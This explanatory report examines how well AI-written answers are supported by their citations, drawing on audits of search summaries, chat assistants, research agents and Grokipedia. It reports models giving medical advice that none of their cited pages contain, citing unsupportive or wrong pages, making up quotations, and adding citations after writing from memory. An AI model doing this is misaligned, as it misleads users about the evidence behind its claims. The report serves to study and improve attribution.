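When writing an answer, a model can add something that none of its sources contain. In one test question, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, advised keeping the child awake. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) that none of the pages it cited gave that advice. A parent would reasonably assume the advice came from those pages.

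Bad citations are especially hard to spot when several models share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes cases in which one model took notes from web pages and another wrote a report from the notes. In one case, the notes contained statistics that the cited page did not support, and the second model copied both the statistics and the citation. Comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the error, because the two matched. A reader had to go back to the original page, as with the quotations that Li Shizhen took from encyclopedias.

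For the final check, developers can split the answer into single facts and have a model compare each one with the documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* found that this improved medical answers more for smaller models than for larger ones. But the checker makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared theirs with human coders on 100 statements, and the two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders thought the page supported a statement that the checker rejected. A system that deleted whatever this checker rejected would lose some well-supported statements.

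### Two measures of citation quality

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose a model makes five statements about Ostrey and cites five web pages, A to E.

| Statement | Citations | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The western harbour is six fathoms deep | A | A gives this depth | Yes |
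| The northern spring flows all year | B | B mentions a trickle after rain | No |
| A reef lies three miles off the southern point | B, C | C gives this distance; B does not mention the reef | Yes |
| There is a mountain in the interior | None | – | No |
| Whalers landed in 1786 | D, E | Both give this year | Yes |

The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations (A, C, D and E) support their statements, so precision is 67%.

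A developer could raise the precision to 80% by deleting the citation for the spring, but the doubtful claim would remain and the reader would lose the page that showed what was wrong with it. Deleting the statements about the spring and the mountain would be better because it would also raise recall to 100%.

Useless citations can also inflate precision. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer had five citations for the book's title and the fact that it was a novel, but none for the length of the coma.

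Citations that only partly support a claim are harder to score. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts.

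Neither measure shows whether the source is any good. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A page selling a vitamin pill may fully support the statement that the pill cures colds but still be an inadequate source.

### What the audits found

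In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, split each response into statements and checked them against the cited sources, making 58,000 comparisons. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported.

When GPT-4o used web search, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses had at least one unsupported statement. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless they were very short, its unsupported statements tended to occur in the same answers. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has a reason to check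 the others.

The broadcasters' study covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists from 22 organisations judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers overall: 15% for Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini. These problems included both missing sources and sources that did not support the answer, so the 31% cannot be converted into precision or recall.

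Broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' material where possible. But the journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their reporting. Among 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, some of which the assistant seemed to have made up. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind was 37%, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run six months earlier.

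Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. They estimate that a cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. This estimate excludes 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, the share falls to about 40%. The questions came from a benchmark for medical AI and were harder than most searches. An earlier study of simpler, non-medical questions found that only 11% of claims lacked support.

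Longer AI-written reports have the same problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages confirmed only 39% to 77% of the facts. Someone who clicked a few links and glanced at the pages would probably have been reassured.

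Citations were less reliable when models could search more. When the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from two to 150, the share of facts confirmed by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% in GPT-5.4's reports and from 80% to 58% in Claude Opus 4.6's. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

Their strict test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was not meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another test in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Figures from different audits are therefore weak evidence of whether citations are improving. The fall with more searching is more informative, because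 the figures being compared came from the same test.

### Citations that come after the answer

A page can support a model's statement without having influenced it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and then cite any page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page was in the model's input, supports the statement, and affected what the model wrote.

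Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for unfaithful citations by planting words. A small model answered questions from five passages and cited one after each sentence. They copied four words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

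The citation moved to the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their test measures this only indirectly, so the true share may be higher or lower. A model that relied on the passages could have taken the planted words as evidence, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if a model answered from memory but kept its first citation because that passage still matched best. The test does show that planting four matching words in a passage is sometimes enough to make a model cite it.

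Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of up to 57%, but did not check how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model cited the planted passage 79% to 90% of the time. These rates are less damning than they look because the researchers had chosen passages the model was already citing elsewhere in the answer.

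Other evidence comes from inside a model. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to attach a citation could be separated from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Either kind of citation is enough to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but the difference matters more for doubtful claims. A system that looks for pages to match a finished sentence can find one for almost any popular mistake, and may pass over the pages that disagree. Once newspapers had repeated the joke about the "Brazilian aardvark", such a system could have cited them as support. Correcting the cited page also will not change an answer that came from training.

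In the study of health questions, AI Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements scored no better against doctors' criteria, and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Google's model may have written from memory and added citations afterwards, though Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. Citations also had little chance to affect the scores, because 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for leaving things out rather than for anything they stated.

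### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

In October 2025 the AI company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which its language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the sources. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects. They first posted the comparison in December 2025, and the current version uses data from September 2026. The table shows what percentage of each encyclopedia's citations go to each kind of source.

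| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Academic | 26.7 | 9.9 |
| Government | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| Companies, on their own business | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Reference works | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Opinion | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4 | 6.6 |

Grokipedia's articles were longer but had fewer citations per 1,000 words, about 22 compared with Wikipedia's 34. The number of citations also rose more steadily with length on Grokipedia, by about 21 for every extra 1,000 words. This could mean that Grokipedia's system adds citations at a fixed rate, whereas Wikipedia's editors add more where people dispute the text. But xAI has not published enough about its methods to confirm this.

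Grokipedia cited itself 269 times across 29 of the articles. That is only about one citation in a thousand, but a reader who follows such a link ends up at another page by the same model.

The comparison does not show which encyclopedia is more accurate, because Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not check whether the sources supported the text. Academic sources are also not always the best ones, since a census is better than a journal article for a town's population. Wikipedia's editors have revised the sampled articles unusually often, so their sourcing may not be typical.

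Some of the categories are also uncertain. One language model sorted all the citations, and a second assigned the same category in 81.8% of a sample. On a set of citations the models had categorized differently, two human coders agreed only 30% of the time. This uncertainty can't easily explain such a large gap in academic sources, but part of the gap may come from books. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, most of which counted as academic, and an AI system that relies on web pages may not be able to read them.

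### Answers that used to be true

A source can fully support an answer that is no longer true. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot's answer even gave the date he died. When asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

Fast-moving news is harder still. The broadcasters asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Articles from different days give different death tolls, each of which may have been right when it appeared, so a model that combines them without their dates can produce an account that was never true.

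Elections also put answers out of date. The EBU and BBC report that when a Portuguese broadcaster asked Copilot who had won the country's legislative elections, it gave information about the 2024 vote and left out the one held just a month before the question, in May 2025. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office.

Developers could have a model print the source's date beside any fact that is likely to change, as sea charts print a year after "Rep". Someone who reads "the deadline for registering to vote is 5 October (page from 2024)" knows to look for a newer page. That date is not always enough, since a page can show today's date above a paragraph that nobody has revised for years. For deadlines and officeholders, the system could search again if an election has taken place since the page appeared.

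### Tracing an answer to the training text

Researchers can try to find which training documents an answer came from, instead of adding citations to it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace searches that text for passages that match an answer word for word. This helps spot copied sentences but misses paraphrases, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents that had no particular effect on the answer. Outsiders can't use the method on models whose developers keep the training text private.

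Another method estimates how much less likely the answer would have been without a given document in the training text. This comes closer to what Wallat and colleagues mean by a faithful citation, but it works poorly when many documents make the same claim. Removing any one of the 38 travel pages about Ostrey would hardly change the model's answer, so each page would seem to have almost no influence, even though together they produced the answer.

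### Storing statements with their sources

A knowledge graph is a database of separate statements in a fixed form, such as "Ostrey – has – spring". Each statement can include its source, date and status. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that anyone can edit, can hold conflicting claims and rank each as preferred, normal or deprecated.

Whether an attribution is correct doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, as Vitali and Pasqual point out in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Archbishop Ussher did say that the Earth was created in 4004 BC, but it was not. Picasso did paint *Guernica*, but a database that cited the biographer Giorgio Vasari for this would be wrong, because Vasari died in 1574. An editor who deleted both entries would lose a correct record of what Ussher believed and a true statement about Picasso.

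Vitali and Pasqual think Wikidata's ranks are too coarse. Their system labels each claim as the source's knowledge, belief or supposition, and keeps each source's claims together so that software can reason about them without treating them as facts. It could label the mountain on Ostrey as the compiler's supposition, and a later copy of the record would still include that label.

*ArchiveLens* (Wu, Yang and Deng, 2026) applies the idea to 445 fire-insurance maps of Chicago from 1918 to 1950. The software records each structure's outline, use and building material, and the map sheet it appears on. A language model then answers questions using only these records. A historian who doubts an answer can check the sheet to see whether the software misread a label.

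These databases cover only what someone has entered, and much of what people ask does not fit into short statements. The language model can also drop the source when it writes its answer. Given a record that a captain reported a spring, it may write that there is a spring.

### Signed file histories

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has a standard for recording the history of photographs, videos and other files. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how the file was made or changed, including any use of AI. It also calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it digitally. If anyone alters the file without updating the record, the code no longer matches, and other software can detect the change.

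Social media sites and messaging apps often strip the record when people share a file, and a screenshot never has it. Some companies also hide a watermark in the picture so that software can find a stored copy of the record. A missing record does not show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures have never had one.

Even an intact record shows only who signed the file and what they declared about its history. A signed scan of the 1908 Admiralty chart would be authentic even though the chart shows Sandy Island, which doesn't exist. If a language model repeats a sentence from a signed document, the signature is not attached to the model's sentence, so the user would still need a citation to find the document.
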